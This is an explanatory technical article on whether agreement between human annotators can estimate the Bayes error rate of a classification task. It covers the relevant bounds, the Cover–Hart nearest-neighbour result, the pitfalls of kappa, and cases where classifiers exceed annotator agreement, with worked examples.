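# Annotator agreement as a proxy for the Bayes error rate of a classification task

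## What are the Bayes error and annotator agreement, and why is one used to estimate the other?

The Bayes error rate, or Bayes error, of a classification task is the lowest expected error rate that any classifier can reach on that task. A better algorithm or a larger training set can bring a classifier closer to the Bayes error but not below it. For almost every real task it is unknown, because computing it requires probabilities that nobody observes. Practitioners therefore usually ask several annotators (people who assign labels to items) to label the same data, measure how often the annotators agree with each other or with an answer key, and treat the result as the best score a machine could get. By this reasoning, if two radiologists agree on 90% of scans, a program that scores 90% cannot improve.

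Annotator agreement and the Bayes error are related but different quantities, and how much they differ depends on details that papers often omit.

### The Bayes error

A classification task consists of a source of inputs and a fixed list of classes. In sorting film reviews, for instance, the input x is the text of a review and the classes are "positive" and "negative". The same text can have different labels, so each input has class probabilities, where p_k(x) is the probability that input x has label k. With two classes, we need only η(x), the probability of class 1.

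A classifier has to commit itself to one class for each input. If it names class k, it errs with probability 1 − p_k(x). Its best choice is therefore the class with the largest probability, which leaves an unavoidable error of 1 − max_k p_k(x) on that input. The average over all inputs is the Bayes error:

R* = E[1 − max_k p_k(x)]

With two classes, the term inside the brackets is the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x). Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) point out in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* that the formula does not involve a classifier. Given the class probabilities for a representative sample of items, one could estimate R* by averaging the smaller probability for each item, without training a model or looking at the items.

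Suppose there are 1,000 film reviews, and each review's label is whatever one randomly picked annotator says. The reviews come in three kinds.

| Kind of review | Share of reviews | Probability of the likelier label | Unavoidable error | Contribution to R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubtful | 20% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 6 points |
| Coin-flip | 10% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 points |

The Bayes error, R*, is 11%, so even a classifier that makes the best possible choice on every review will get about 110 in every 1,000 wrong. The coin-flip reviews are a tenth of the data but account for nearly half of this error, so a modest change in the mix of reviews can change R* substantially. A model with 15% error on the full set has only 4 percentage points of reducible error, which a better model could remove.

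R* also depends on which inputs the classifier receives. Extra information can lower R* but cannot raise it, since a classifier can ignore it. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, describe an example using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Its makers found the pictures by searching the internet for the name of each class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and then had people filter out the mislabelled ones. The labels therefore behave as if they had been assigned to the full-size pictures. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, between 47 and 63 annotators labelled each shrunken test picture. These annotators had less information and were less certain. The Bayes error estimated from their labels is higher than the test error of a Vision Transformer, a modern image classifier,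 on the original labels. This is possible because the two sets of labels belong to different tasks, and the true Bayes error of a task only limits classifiers on that task.

### Three kinds of reference label

A prediction is an error when it differs from the reference label, the label used to score it. Datasets use three kinds of reference label.

The simplest is one annotator's label, as in the film reviews. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) defines the class probabilities for emotion recognition as the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a given population, working under given guidelines, assigns each label. A different population or different guidelines would give a different Bayes error. The annotator can also be a particular person or team. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024)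 concerns programs that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. Earlier studies found 82% to 88% agreement between readers of such recordings, and the authors had previously discussed that range as a possible limit on models. They found that the limit does not apply to TUAB, a widely used dataset, which they attribute to a single team having supplied its labels. A model can learn that team's habits, including those that other experts would dispute. For a second dataset, AutoTUAB, the authors still expect a ceiling close to the usual agreement range.

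Many datasets combine several annotators' answers into one aggregated label, either by majority vote or through an adjudicator. In *SNPPhenA*, a corpus of sentences about links between genetic variants and bodily traits, two annotators labelled every sentence and a third resolved their disagreements.

The remaining kind is an external truth, a fact that someone establishes without having people look at the item. For a scan of a suspected tumour, this can be the biopsy result. Annotators may all give the scan the same label and still be wrong about the tumour.

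Inoshita argues that a ceiling on accuracy is meaningless until the evaluator specifies which reference applies. Inoshita also considers scoring a model against a soft label, which is an estimate of an item's class probabilities, often the share of annotators who chose each class. This score is a distance between two distributions, so it does not translate directly into an error rate.

### Agreement, human error and kappa

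The agreement rate A is the probability that two different annotators give the same item the same label. The disagreement rate is D = 1 − A. Both can be estimated from the annotators' labels alone. Measuring human error also requires reference labels, because it is the rate at which annotators' labels differ from them. Two annotators who share a misconception can therefore agree perfectly and still have a high human error.

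The film reviews show how the quantities come apart. Assume that annotators work independently and choose labels with the probabilities in the table above. On a doubtful review, two annotators both pick the likelier label with probability 0.49 and both pick the other with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. They agree on half of the coin-flip reviews and on all of the clear ones. The agreement rate is therefore 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.58 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 86.6%, and the disagreement rate is 13.4%. The Bayes error and the human error depend on the reference label:

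| Reference label | Bayes error | Human error | Disagreement between two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other annotator | 11.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Majority of three other annotators | 9.3% | 12.7% | 13.4% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 5.0% | 11.0% | 13.4% |

Every row uses the same annotators and reviews, and only the predictability of the reference changes. On a doubtful review, a single annotator picks the likelier label 70% of the time, and the majority of three picks it 78.4% of the time. A very large panel almost always picks it, so only the coin-flip reviews remain unpredictable. Disagreement equals human error in the first row because the reference there is a second annotator. The table can't include a row for an external truth because the annotators' labels don't determine how often they are right.

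Published work does not always distinguish these quantities. Ngai and Yarowsky's *Rule Writing or Annotation* had seven computer science students mark the simple noun phrases in 100 sentences and scored them against the Penn Treebank, a standard annotated corpus. The students' F-measures ranged from 83.9 to 92.9. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of marked phrases that are correct, and recall, the share of correct phrases that the annotator marked. The paper describes each student's score as agreement with the gold standard, and as in effect an upper bound for any system trained on that student's labels. These scores measure human error against a reference and do not show how often the students agreed with one another.

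There is a further complication, which is that many papers report agreement in a form corrected for chance. The motive is sound. If two annotators each mark 1% of the words in a text as names, and never mark the same word, they still "agree" on 98% of the words. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction for two annotators, compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that the two would reach by labelling at random, each at their own usual rates:

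κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *Automated information extraction model enhancing traditional Chinese medicine RCT evidence extraction (Evi-BERT)* reports a check in which two people each labelled the same 2,424 annotations "accurate" or "ambiguous". Both chose "accurate" for 1,746 and both chose "ambiguous" for 504, so P_o is 2,250 out of 2,424, or 92.8%. One person chose "accurate" for 76.9% of the items and the other for 74.3%. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.769 × 0.743 + 0.231 × 0.257, or 63.1%, of the items. Kappa is then (0.9282 − 0.6309) / (1 − 0.6309), about 0.806.

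These two people disagreed on 7.2% of the items, yet 1 − κ is 0.19, which is not a share of items and should not be read as an error rate. The gap between raw agreement and kappa depends on how evenly the annotators use the classes. In *SNPPhenA*, 91% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.79. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight people rated 20 observations on each checklist item, and on one item they reached 97% agreement with a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, which handles more than two annotators). Nearly all the answers to that item were the same, so chance alone would have produced nearly all of the agreement. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a survey of agreement measures, that scores on different measures are not always comparable for such reasons. The Bayes error is not corrected for chance, so the raw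 agreement rate is the relevant input for estimating it, and kappa is better suited to judging whether annotators apply guidelines consistently.

Comparisons between people and machines often use a different measure for each. According to Boguslav and Cohen, in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, researchers in language processing typically compare an agreement score with a system's F-measure. In some tasks, such as marking names in running text, chance agreement is close to zero, so the agreement score kappa is about equal to the F-measure. The two usually differ in tasks with two or three classes. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) avoids the problem by using Krippendorff's alpha to measure both annotator agreement and classifier performance.

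However it is measured, disagreement has two sources that look the same in the data. One is ambiguity, the uncertainty about the label that remains when every annotator is careful and sees the whole input. The other is mistakes, such as misclicks, misread guidelines and lapses from fatigue. Mistakes contribute to label noise, the differences between the recorded labels and the labels one wants to predict. If the reference is a random annotator's recorded label, mistakes are part of the class probabilities and raise R* along with ambiguity. If the reference is the label a careful annotator would have given, mistakes are not part of R*, and an estimate that includes them will usually be too high. This distinction matters for the plug-in estimate, the most obvious way to estimate the Bayes error from annotators' labels, which puts the observed label shares into the formula for R* as if they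 were the true probabilities.

### Why people want the number

The first use of a Bayes error estimate is to decide whether to keep trying to improve a model. A developer cannot tell from test error alone whether the remaining mistakes come from the model or from the task. Ushio and colleagues note that once the best existing model is close to the Bayes error, further attempts at improvement waste time, money and energy. The Bayes error varies widely between tasks. Ishida and colleagues contrast natural images, where it tends to be low (they cite a 0.21% test error on handwritten digits), with medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the correct label. A 5% error that would be poor for natural images might therefore be excellent for medical ones.

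The second use is to detect misleading results. No classifier can have a true error rate below the Bayes error, so if a model's test error falls below the estimate, one of the two numbers must be misleading. Ishida and colleagues suggest overfitting to the test set, meaning that developers have tuned their models to the particular test items, or the models have trained on them, and the score no longer predicts performance on new data. Inoshita adopts a fixed rule. If a classifier beats its estimated ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, the result triggers a warning that the estimate is off, that test labels have leaked, or that the ceiling and the score use different reference labels. The rule does not allow the conclusion that the classifier is superhuman. CIFAR-10H shows that the estimated ceiling may well be the number that is wrong.

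Both uses can do harm if the estimate is wrong. If the estimated limit is too pessimistic, a team stops early or discards a dataset that is still useful. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, give the example of SimLex-999, a benchmark in which people rate how similar two words are. It was built in part because automatic methods had already reached what its creators called the "inter-annotator agreement ceiling" on older benchmarks. Richie and colleagues argue that if agreement is not a ceiling, the field could have kept using the older benchmarks to guide research, with less need to pay for new annotations.

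### Where the proxy came from

*Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs* (Gale, Church and Yarowsky, 1992) is an early and influential statement of the idea. Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which meaning a word has in context, such as whether "crane" is a bird or a machine. Gale, Church and Yarowsky had built two systems at AT&T Bell Laboratories that seemed to them remarkably good, and they wanted firmer evidence. Their lower bound was the accuracy of a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent sense, about 75% on ambiguous words. They based the upper bound on how often human annotators agreed with one another.

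Their reason for the second choice was more modest than later versions. They assumed that unreliable human judgments limit what an experimenter can measure. If the people who supply the answers cannot agree, the experimenter cannot show that one good system is better than another, even if it is. This assumption is about evaluation and does not imply that a machine cannot perform better.

Their figures show how unstable such a bound is. Julia Jorgensen had nine people sort sentences containing twelve common nouns into piles by meaning, and Gale and colleagues calculated 68% agreement from her results. This put the upper bound below the lower bound, which is the score of a program that ignores context. They concluded that the task was too hard for the annotators to leave any room for measurement, and they turned to an easier one. Five people (the three authors and two colleagues) judged whether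 a given word had the same meaning in both snippets of text in each of 82 pairs. Agreement rose to 96.8%.

The easier task explains much of the rise from 68% to 96.8%, as Gale and colleagues acknowledge, but the two percentages also measure different things. The 68% is an agreement rate, the share of possible agreements between people that occurred. The 96.8% is one minus the human error against an aggregated label. It is the average rate at which each annotator matched the majority of the five, which includes the annotator's own vote. The published counts for the five annotators imply that any two of them agreed on roughly 94% of the pairs.

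The same paper applies the idea to part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. It puts the baseline at about 90% and the limit set by human agreement at about 95%, with most programs already at or near that limit. The paper suggests refining the experiments so that differences between programs would show again, rather than concluding that tagging was finished.

Later writers often dropped the distinction between a limit on measuring performance and a limit on performance itself. Boguslav and Cohen collected six explicit statements of the ceiling, including the 1992 paper's, and found no source that establishes it. One of the six, by Resnik and Lin, stays close to the original and refers to a limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". In another, Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim say that average agreement should count as an upper bound "on the accuracy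 of any classifier". This is a much stronger claim, and it amounts to treating disagreement as a lower bound on the Bayes error. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* presents the idea as a hypothesis and tests it by comparing annotators with a classifier on 13 languages. Roberts and colleagues, quoted in *SemClinBr*, deny that agreement between annotators is an upper bound and treat it as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is".

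The stronger version still spread after Boguslav and Cohen published their objections. Richie and colleagues list later papers in medical, psychological and computational outlets that repeat it, along with university lectures and the slides for a standard textbook on language processing.

Outside language processing, the proxy owes much of its popularity to Andrew Ng, a computer scientist whose online courses have introduced many practitioners to machine learning. Ng uses human error rather than annotator agreement as the proxy, and compares it with a model's error to decide what to work on next. Suppose a model makes 6% errors on its training data and 9% on new data. If people make 1% errors, the model has 5 points of what Ng calls avoidable bias. This is more than the 3-point gap between its training and new-data errors, so a bigger network or longer training is the first thing to try.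 If people make 5.5% errors, the avoidable bias is only half a point, and more data or methods that help the model generalise are the better choice. For the human figure, Ng recommends the lowest error that any person or group achieves, which in the course's medical example is that of a team of experienced doctors. Ng also warns that the method gives less guidance once a model outperforms people, because human error then no longer indicates how much error is left to remove.

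## What does disagreement imply if each annotator's label is a random draw from the class probabilities?

The simplest case is the one behind the film reviews. Every annotator who sees input x draws a label at random from the class probabilities p(x), independently of the other annotators, and the reference label is one more such draw. Annotators may make mistakes, provided that everyone is equally likely to make the same mistake on the same item. Real annotators are rarely so uniform, but in this case the agreement rate gives both an upper and a lower bound on the Bayes error. This is close to the opposite of the usual claim that agreement is a ceiling.

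### Agreement is a floor on the best accuracy

Two annotators both choose class k for input x with probability p_k(x)². Adding over the classes and averaging over the inputs gives the agreement rate:

A = E[Σ p_k(x)²]

From the formula for the Bayes error, the best possible accuracy is

1 − R* = E[max p_k(x)]

For each item, Σ p_k² is a weighted average of the class probabilities, with each probability as its own weight. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so Σ p_k² ≤ max p_k. *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018) proves the same inequality in terms of errors, as a lemma that 1 − max p_k is at most the probability that two independent draws differ.

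In the other direction, the sum of squares contains the square of the largest probability, so (max p_k)² ≤ Σ p_k² and therefore max p_k ≤ √(Σ p_k²). The average of a set of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, so both inequalities survive averaging over the inputs:

A ≤ 1 − R* ≤ √A

The left-hand inequality can also be explained without algebra. An annotator is a kind of classifier, and under these assumptions an annotator's label matches the reference label with probability A, so the best classifier must do at least as well. It usually does better, because annotators sometimes give the less likely label and the best classifier never does. On a doubtful film review, two annotators agree 58% of the time, but a program that always gives the more likely label matches an annotator 70% of the time.

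If annotators agree on 80% of items, the best possible accuracy is between 80% and 89.4%. It equals 80% only if, on every item, all the labels an annotator might give are equally likely.

In Gale, Church and Yarowsky's first attempt at an upper bound, agreement was 68%, yet a program that ignored context scored 75%, above the supposed limit. If labels were random draws and both figures described the same sentences, 68% agreement would be compatible with a best accuracy anywhere from 68% to 82%, so a score of 75% would not be a contradiction.

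### The nearest-neighbour connection

A 1967 result by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart on the nearest-neighbour classifier gives a tighter upper limit than √A. This classifier stores a set of labelled examples and gives each new input the label of the most similar one.

With unlimited examples, the nearest one is practically identical to the new input and has practically the same class probabilities. The copied label and the reference label are then separate random draws from p(x). The rule is wrong when the two draws differ, which happens with probability D = 1 − A. The disagreement rate between two annotators therefore equals the large-sample error of the nearest-neighbour rule, and anything Cover and Hart proved about that error also holds for D.

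Their bound follows from asking how much disagreement a given amount of unavoidable error can produce. Let r be the unavoidable error on one item, 1 − max p_k. For a fixed r, two annotators disagree most often when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The chance of disagreement on that item is then

1 − (1 − r)² − r²/(K − 1) = r(2 − Kr/(K − 1))

As a function of r, this expression curves downwards, so its average over items is at most its value at the average r, which is R*. That gives

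D ≤ R*(2 − KR*/(K − 1))

and solving for R* gives

R* ≥ ((K − 1)/K) × (1 − √(1 − KD/(K − 1)))

With two classes this becomes

R* ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2D))/2

As the number of classes grows, the bound falls towards 1 − √A, which is the simpler limit from the previous derivation.

Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, write the same bound as D divided by 1 + √(1 − KD/(K − 1)). This form is handy for mental arithmetic because the divisor lies between 1 and 2, so the Bayes error is always between half the disagreement rate and the full rate. When disagreement is low, the lower limit is very close to half the disagreement rate.

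| Agreement rate | Lowest possible R*, two classes | Lowest possible R*, ten classes | Highest possible R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 5.3% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 80% | 11.3% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 70% | 18.4% | 16.5% | 30% |
| 60% | 27.6% | 22.9% | 40% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 30.0% | 50% |

The film reviews have a disagreement rate of 13.4%, which puts R* between 7.2% and 13.4%. The true value is 11%.

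In the two-class column, 50% agreement leaves no uncertainty about the Bayes error rate. Two random draws from two classes agree at least half the time, and exactly half only if both classes are equally likely for every item. With K classes, agreement cannot fall below 1/K in this model. A lower observed rate is due to sampling noise or a failure of the assumptions, and it makes the number under the square root negative. *Bayes, not Naïve* (2017), which applies the formula to nearest-neighbour errors, handles such noise by capping KD/(K − 1) at 1.

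That paper concerns website fingerprinting, in which an eavesdropper tries to work out from encrypted traffic which web page someone is visiting. It uses the Cover–Hart bound to estimate an error rate that no attacker using a given set of traffic features could beat. On undefended traffic from 100 pages, each loaded 90 times over the anonymity network Tor, the estimated limit ranged from 5.8% to 12.2%, depending on the features and the measure of similarity. When two annotators label the same item, the "neighbour" is at distance zero, so an estimate based on their labels doesn't depend on a measure of similarity or on whether the nearest-neighbour rule has converged, and is subject only to ordinary sampling error.

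Sampling error can still be substantial. Suppose two annotators each label 500 items in two classes and agree on 400. Their disagreement rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16.5% to 23.5%. Including that uncertainty widens the range for R* from 11.3–20% to roughly 9–23.5%. James recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement scores, which matters more when the score is used in another calculation.

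Renggli and colleagues built the bound into a tool called Snoopy, which helps people decide whether a machine-learning project is feasible. The user supplies a labelled dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy runs the nearest-neighbour rule on several pre-trained representations of the inputs, converts each error rate into an estimate with the formula above, keeps the smallest estimate, and reports whether the target is realistic. Renggli and colleagues acknowledge that Snoopy could wrongly report that a target is realistic, partly because the Cover–Hart limit is not always tight.

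An agreement rate is enough to decide whether some accuracy targets are achievable, but not those in a middle range. If two annotators agree on 80% of items in a two-class task, 92% accuracy is out of reach and 78% is achievable in principle, but the agreement rate is not enough to decide whether 85% is achievable.

### Two datasets with 80% agreement

The gap exists because the same amount of disagreement can be distributed over the items in different ways. Consider two datasets, each with two classes:

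- In the **even dataset**, every item is slightly doubtful. One label has probability 0.887 and the other 0.113.
- In the **mixed dataset**, 60% of items are certain and 40% are coin flips.

On each item of the even dataset, two annotators agree with probability 0.887² + 0.113², or 80%. In the mixed dataset, they always agree on the certain items and agree on half of the coin flips, for a total of 60% + 20% = 80%. The best classifier is wrong on 11.3% of the even dataset and on 20% of the mixed dataset, where it gets half of the coin flips wrong. These error rates are the two ends of the range in the table, so no formula that uses only the agreement rate can narrow that range.

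A model with 80% accuracy on the mixed dataset has reached the limit, so more work on it would be wasted. A model with the same accuracy on the even dataset could still gain up to 8.7 percentage points.

With two classes, adding a third annotator and counting how often all three agree gives no information beyond the pairwise disagreement rate D. All three choose the same label with probability η³ + (1 − η)³ = 1 − 3η(1 − η), and a given pair disagrees with probability 2η(1 − η). The rate of three-way agreement is therefore 1 − 3D/2, however the disagreement is distributed across items. With D = 20%, it is 70% in both datasets.

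A fourth annotator does add information. Four annotators split two against two on an item with probability 6η²(1 − η)², and D does not determine the average of this probability over items. For a given D, the average is larger when the doubt is concentrated in a few items.

| | Even dataset | Mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators agree | 80% | 80% |
| Three annotators are unanimous | 70% | 70% |
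| Four annotators split two against two | 6% | 15% |
| Five annotators are unanimous | 55% | 62.5% |
| Ten annotators are unanimous | 30% | 60% |
| Bayes error against one annotator | 11.3% | 20% |

Most real datasets will lie somewhere between these two, and there the fourth label narrows the range. Suppose pairs of annotators agree 80% of the time and groups of four split evenly 10% of the time. The Bayes error must then be between 12.7% and 16.0%, a range of just over 3 percentage points, compared with almost 9 from pairwise agreement alone. The lowest value occurs if 40% of items have a certain label and the more likely label has probability 0.79 on the rest. The highest occurs if both labels are equally likely on 23% of items and the more likely label has probability 0.94 on the rest.

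With four labels per item, we can also check more directly by using the majority vote of three annotators to predict the fourth annotator's label. In the even dataset, this prediction is right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a single annotator, so the best accuracy is above the agreement rate. In the mixed dataset, the majority of three does no better than one annotator, because nobody can predict a coin flip. The vote acts as a classifier, so its error is an upper limit on R*. It corresponds to a nearest-neighbour rule that uses three neighbours instead of one. Renggli and colleagues describe the matching lower limit, for several neighbours and more than two classes, as an open problem.

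As the number of annotators grows, the share who choose each label approaches the class probability, so the plug-in estimate, which is the average minority share, approaches the Bayes error. With few annotators, however, the estimate can fall outside the range of Bayes errors that the agreement rate allows. If two people label each item, the minority share is one half when they disagree and zero when they agree, so the estimate is D/2. With three people, the minority share is one third on 3D/2 of the items and zero on the rest, which also gives D/2. The estimate for either of the 80% datasets is therefore 10%, although no two-class dataset with 80% agreement has a Bayes error below 11.3%. Ishida and colleagues prove that this kind of bias disappears as the number of labels per item increases.

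### When the reference is a majority vote

So far the reference label has come from a single annotator. Many test sets use a majority vote instead, which is easier to predict, as the film reviews showed.

If each annotator picks the more likely of an item's two labels with probability 0.7, the lowest possible error against one annotator's label is 30%. At least three of five annotators pick the more likely label with probability 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, so the lowest possible error against their majority vote is about 16%. Voting doesn't reduce the error on items whose two labels are equally likely, so the Bayes error of the mixed dataset stays at 20%.

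| Reference label | Best error on an item with p = 0.7 | Bayes error, even dataset | Bayes error, mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 30% | 11.3% | 20% |
| Majority of three | 21.6% | 3.5% | 20% |
| Majority of five | 16.3% | 1.2% | 20% |
| Majority of 21 | 2.6% | under 0.01% | 20% |

When the reference label is a majority vote in a two-class task with an odd number of voters, the agreement rate between individuals, A, is still a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, because the vote is at least as predictable as one person's label. But √A is no longer an upper bound. When individuals agree 80% of the time and the reference is a majority vote of five, the Bayes error can be anywhere from 1.2% to 20%. A model that scores 95% on such a test set has not necessarily overfitted or been trained on the test labels, although 95% would be impossible against single annotators'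 labels.

Inoshita points out that a majority vote of a few people is still random. On the item with p = 0.7, the majority votes of two separate panels of five would differ 27% of the time. The Cover–Hart argument can still give a usable bound, because it needs only two independent draws from whatever process produces the reference label, and that process can be a panel vote. If ten people label each item, an evaluator can divide them into two panels of five and measure how often the panels' votes differ. In the even dataset they differ on 2.4% of items, which puts the Bayes error for majority-of-five labels between 1.2% and 2.4%. In the mixed dataset they differ on 20%, and the range is 11.3% to 20%, as before.

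An annotator's measured error against a majority vote also depends on whether their own label is part of that vote. On the item with p = 0.7, an outsider disagrees with the majority of five 36.5% of the time. A member of the panel disagrees with it only 25.4% of the time, because the member's own vote counts toward the majority. This effect raised the 96.8% figure that Gale and colleagues took as their upper bound. The outsider's and the member's error rates are both well above the lowest possible error of 16.3%, so neither would be a good estimate of it.

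### Why kappa is not enough

Papers that report only kappa leave out something that these bounds need. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives

D = (1 − κ)(1 − P_e)

where P_e is the agreement expected by chance. To get from kappa to D, and from there to a range for R*, one needs P_e, which depends on how often each class occurs.

Kappa can be low even when the Bayes error is small. Suppose that 95% of labels are "normal" and 5% are "abnormal", and that two annotators agree on 92% of items. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16, which is poor agreement by common rules of thumb. But the 8% disagreement rate implies a Bayes error of at least 4.2%, and the Bayes error cannot be above 5%, because a program that always answers "normal" is wrong only 5% of the time.

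Suppose that the two classes are equally common and kappa is again 0.16. Chance agreement is 50%, so the annotators disagree on 42% of items, and the Bayes error is between 30% and 42%. A kappa of 0.16 is therefore compatible with a Bayes error near 5% or near 40%.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example with real ratings. Two examiners each rated 60 eyes yes or no and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. Both said yes for 52 of those eyes and no for one, and kappa was 0.18. The paper also presents an altered version of the data in which the 53 agreements are 27 yeses and 26 noes. Observed agreement is still 88%, but kappa rises to 0.77.

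If these percentages held exactly and the examiners' ratings were random draws from the class probabilities, the Bayes error would be at least 6.2% in both versions. In the original data it could not exceed 7.5%, the share of ratings that were "no". In the balanced version, which has a much higher kappa, it could be as high as 11.7%.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports the statistician Kilem Gwet's objection that chance agreement, P_e, should not be calculated from the overall class frequencies. Different versions of kappa calculate P_e differently, so anyone converting a published kappa back into a disagreement rate needs to know which version the paper used.

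Kappa's sensitivity to class balance is less strange once it is clear what kappa measures. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, observed that researchers usually define kappa by the steps for computing it, and proposed a definition in terms of a population instead. In the random-draw model with two classes, the population value has a simple form. If π is the overall share of class 1, then

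κ = Var(η) / (π(1 − π))

The numerator is the variance of η across items, and the denominator is the total variance of the labels. Kappa is therefore the share of label variance that comes from differences between items. It is high when class probabilities vary widely across items and low when they are all alike. The Bayes error instead measures how uncertain the label remains once the item is known.

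In the even dataset, kappa depends on how the likelier labels are divided between the classes, but the Bayes error R* does not. If class 1 is the likelier label on every item, then η is 0.887 throughout, its variance is zero, and kappa is exactly 0. If class 1 is the likelier label on half of the items and class 2 on the other half, kappa is 0.6. In both versions, annotators agree 80% of the time and R* is 11.3%. The mixed dataset, with its certain items divided equally between the classes, also has a kappa of 0.6, but its Bayes error is 20%.

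Correcting for chance is still reasonable, since an error of 50% means something different with two classes than with a hundred, but the correction can come after the bound. *Bayes, not Naïve* first estimates the lowest possible error from uncorrected error rates, then divides it by the error of random guessing. The result is 0 if an attacker could identify every page and 1 if no attacker could do better than guess. An evaluator with annotators' labels can likewise compute the range for R* from the raw disagreement rate, then compare both ends with the error of always choosing the most common class.

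## Can a classifier agree with annotators more than they agree with each other?

Trained classifiers sometimes match annotators' labels more often than the annotators match each other's. The random-draw model allows for this, because under it the best possible accuracy is at least the agreement rate. But the model treats annotators as interchangeable and describes the best possible classifier, which developers rarely have. It therefore doesn't show whether real classifiers beat the agreement of real annotators, and the evidence on that is uneven.

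### Published counterexamples

Besides looking for a source for the ceiling, Boguslav and Cohen looked for systems that had exceeded it. A literature search service used Google Scholar to find about 100 papers that mention an agreement score and an F-measure close together, then checked them by hand. It found 20 systems in six papers that scored above the annotators' agreement. Their tasks included marking medical terms in clinical notes, finding heart attacks in health records, and detecting misplaced word stress in French speakers' German. Across the 20 systems, the median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

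This refutes the claim that agreement always limits performance. It can't show how often systems exceed agreement, because the service was looking for cases where they did. Boguslav and Cohen also analysed systems that scored below agreement, for which the median agreement was 0.765 and the median score was 0.587.

A more serious weakness is that most of these papers compare a kappa score for the annotators with an F-measure for the system. Suppose two classes are equally common and two annotators disagree on 20% of items, equally often in each direction. Their kappa is 0.6, but if one annotator's labels serve as the reference, the other's F-measure is 0.8. A program no better than a third annotator would then seem to beat human agreement by 20 points. The objection is weaker for tasks like marking medical terms, where the two measures nearly coincide. It is also weaker for a 2015 competition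 on extracting events and times from Mayo Clinic notes, where a few systems scored above the agreement between individual annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

Boguslav and Cohen argue that the 20 results are not just noise, because agreement and system scores are strongly correlated among them (0.81). But separating the systems that score above agreement from those that score below it would produce a correlation by itself. If two unrelated scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we keep only the cases where the second is higher, the correlation among those cases is 0.5. Boguslav and Cohen's other figures fit this explanation, since the correlation is 0.65 among systems below agreement and only 0.51 across both groups combined.

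*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) avoids the mismatch by using weighted kappa to measure both how well annotators agree with each other and how well an automatic judge agrees with them. Four people and the judge graded the same 168 images. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.531, and the judge's kappa with each person ranged from 0.532 to 0.581. The judge therefore agreed with the annotators slightly more than they agreed with each other, although the margin is small for so few images. Its kappa with their majority label was much higher, 0.729, but a majority label is easier to predict than one person's. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) also compares its model with an aggregate of human ratings. The model came within one point of the mean human rating of scientific figures 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. The paper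 notes that these are different quantities and do not show superhuman performance.

### Two ways to beat agreement

Richie and colleagues used simulations to compare a model and its annotators on the same measure. In the first simulation, each item is a number x drawn from a standard normal distribution. Two annotators independently assign it to class 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so labels are close to random for items near zero and nearly certain for extreme items. Each annotator labels half of the 1,000 training items, and both label all 100 test items. A logistic regression, a simple model with exactly the right form for this task, learns from the training labels.

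Over 100 runs, the model's average F-measure against the two annotators was 0.67, while the annotators scored only 0.58 against each other. In kappa, the figures were 0.35 and 0.16. The formulas for random draws predict almost exactly this result. With these class probabilities, two annotators should agree on 58.7% of items, and the best possible classifier should match an annotator on 67.5%. (The classes are equally common here, so the F-measure and accuracy are about the same.)

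The model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other because it averages out random variation in their labels. It has learned from many noisy labels on similar items which class is more likely at each value of x, and it always chooses that class, while annotators sometimes choose another.

The second simulation was less favorable to the model. Richie and colleagues varied how far apart the annotators' thresholds for class 1 were, how consistently each annotator applied a threshold, and how much the annotators relied on a second variable that the model could not see. They also tested a handicapped model that sampled its answers from its estimated probabilities. They ran each of the 54 combinations 400 times, and agreement among annotators exceeded the model's performance in only 8 combinations. The annotators used the hidden variable in all eight, and the model was the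 handicapped one in seven.

Richie and colleagues chose the range for the hidden variable so that both outcomes would occur, so the 8 in 54 does not estimate how often annotators agree with each other more than with the classifier in practice. Even at its strongest setting, the hidden variable accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the score behind the annotators' choices, and real models can miss much more than that. They suggest that this is why older language systems usually scored below inter-annotator agreement, and they expect better models to exceed it more often.

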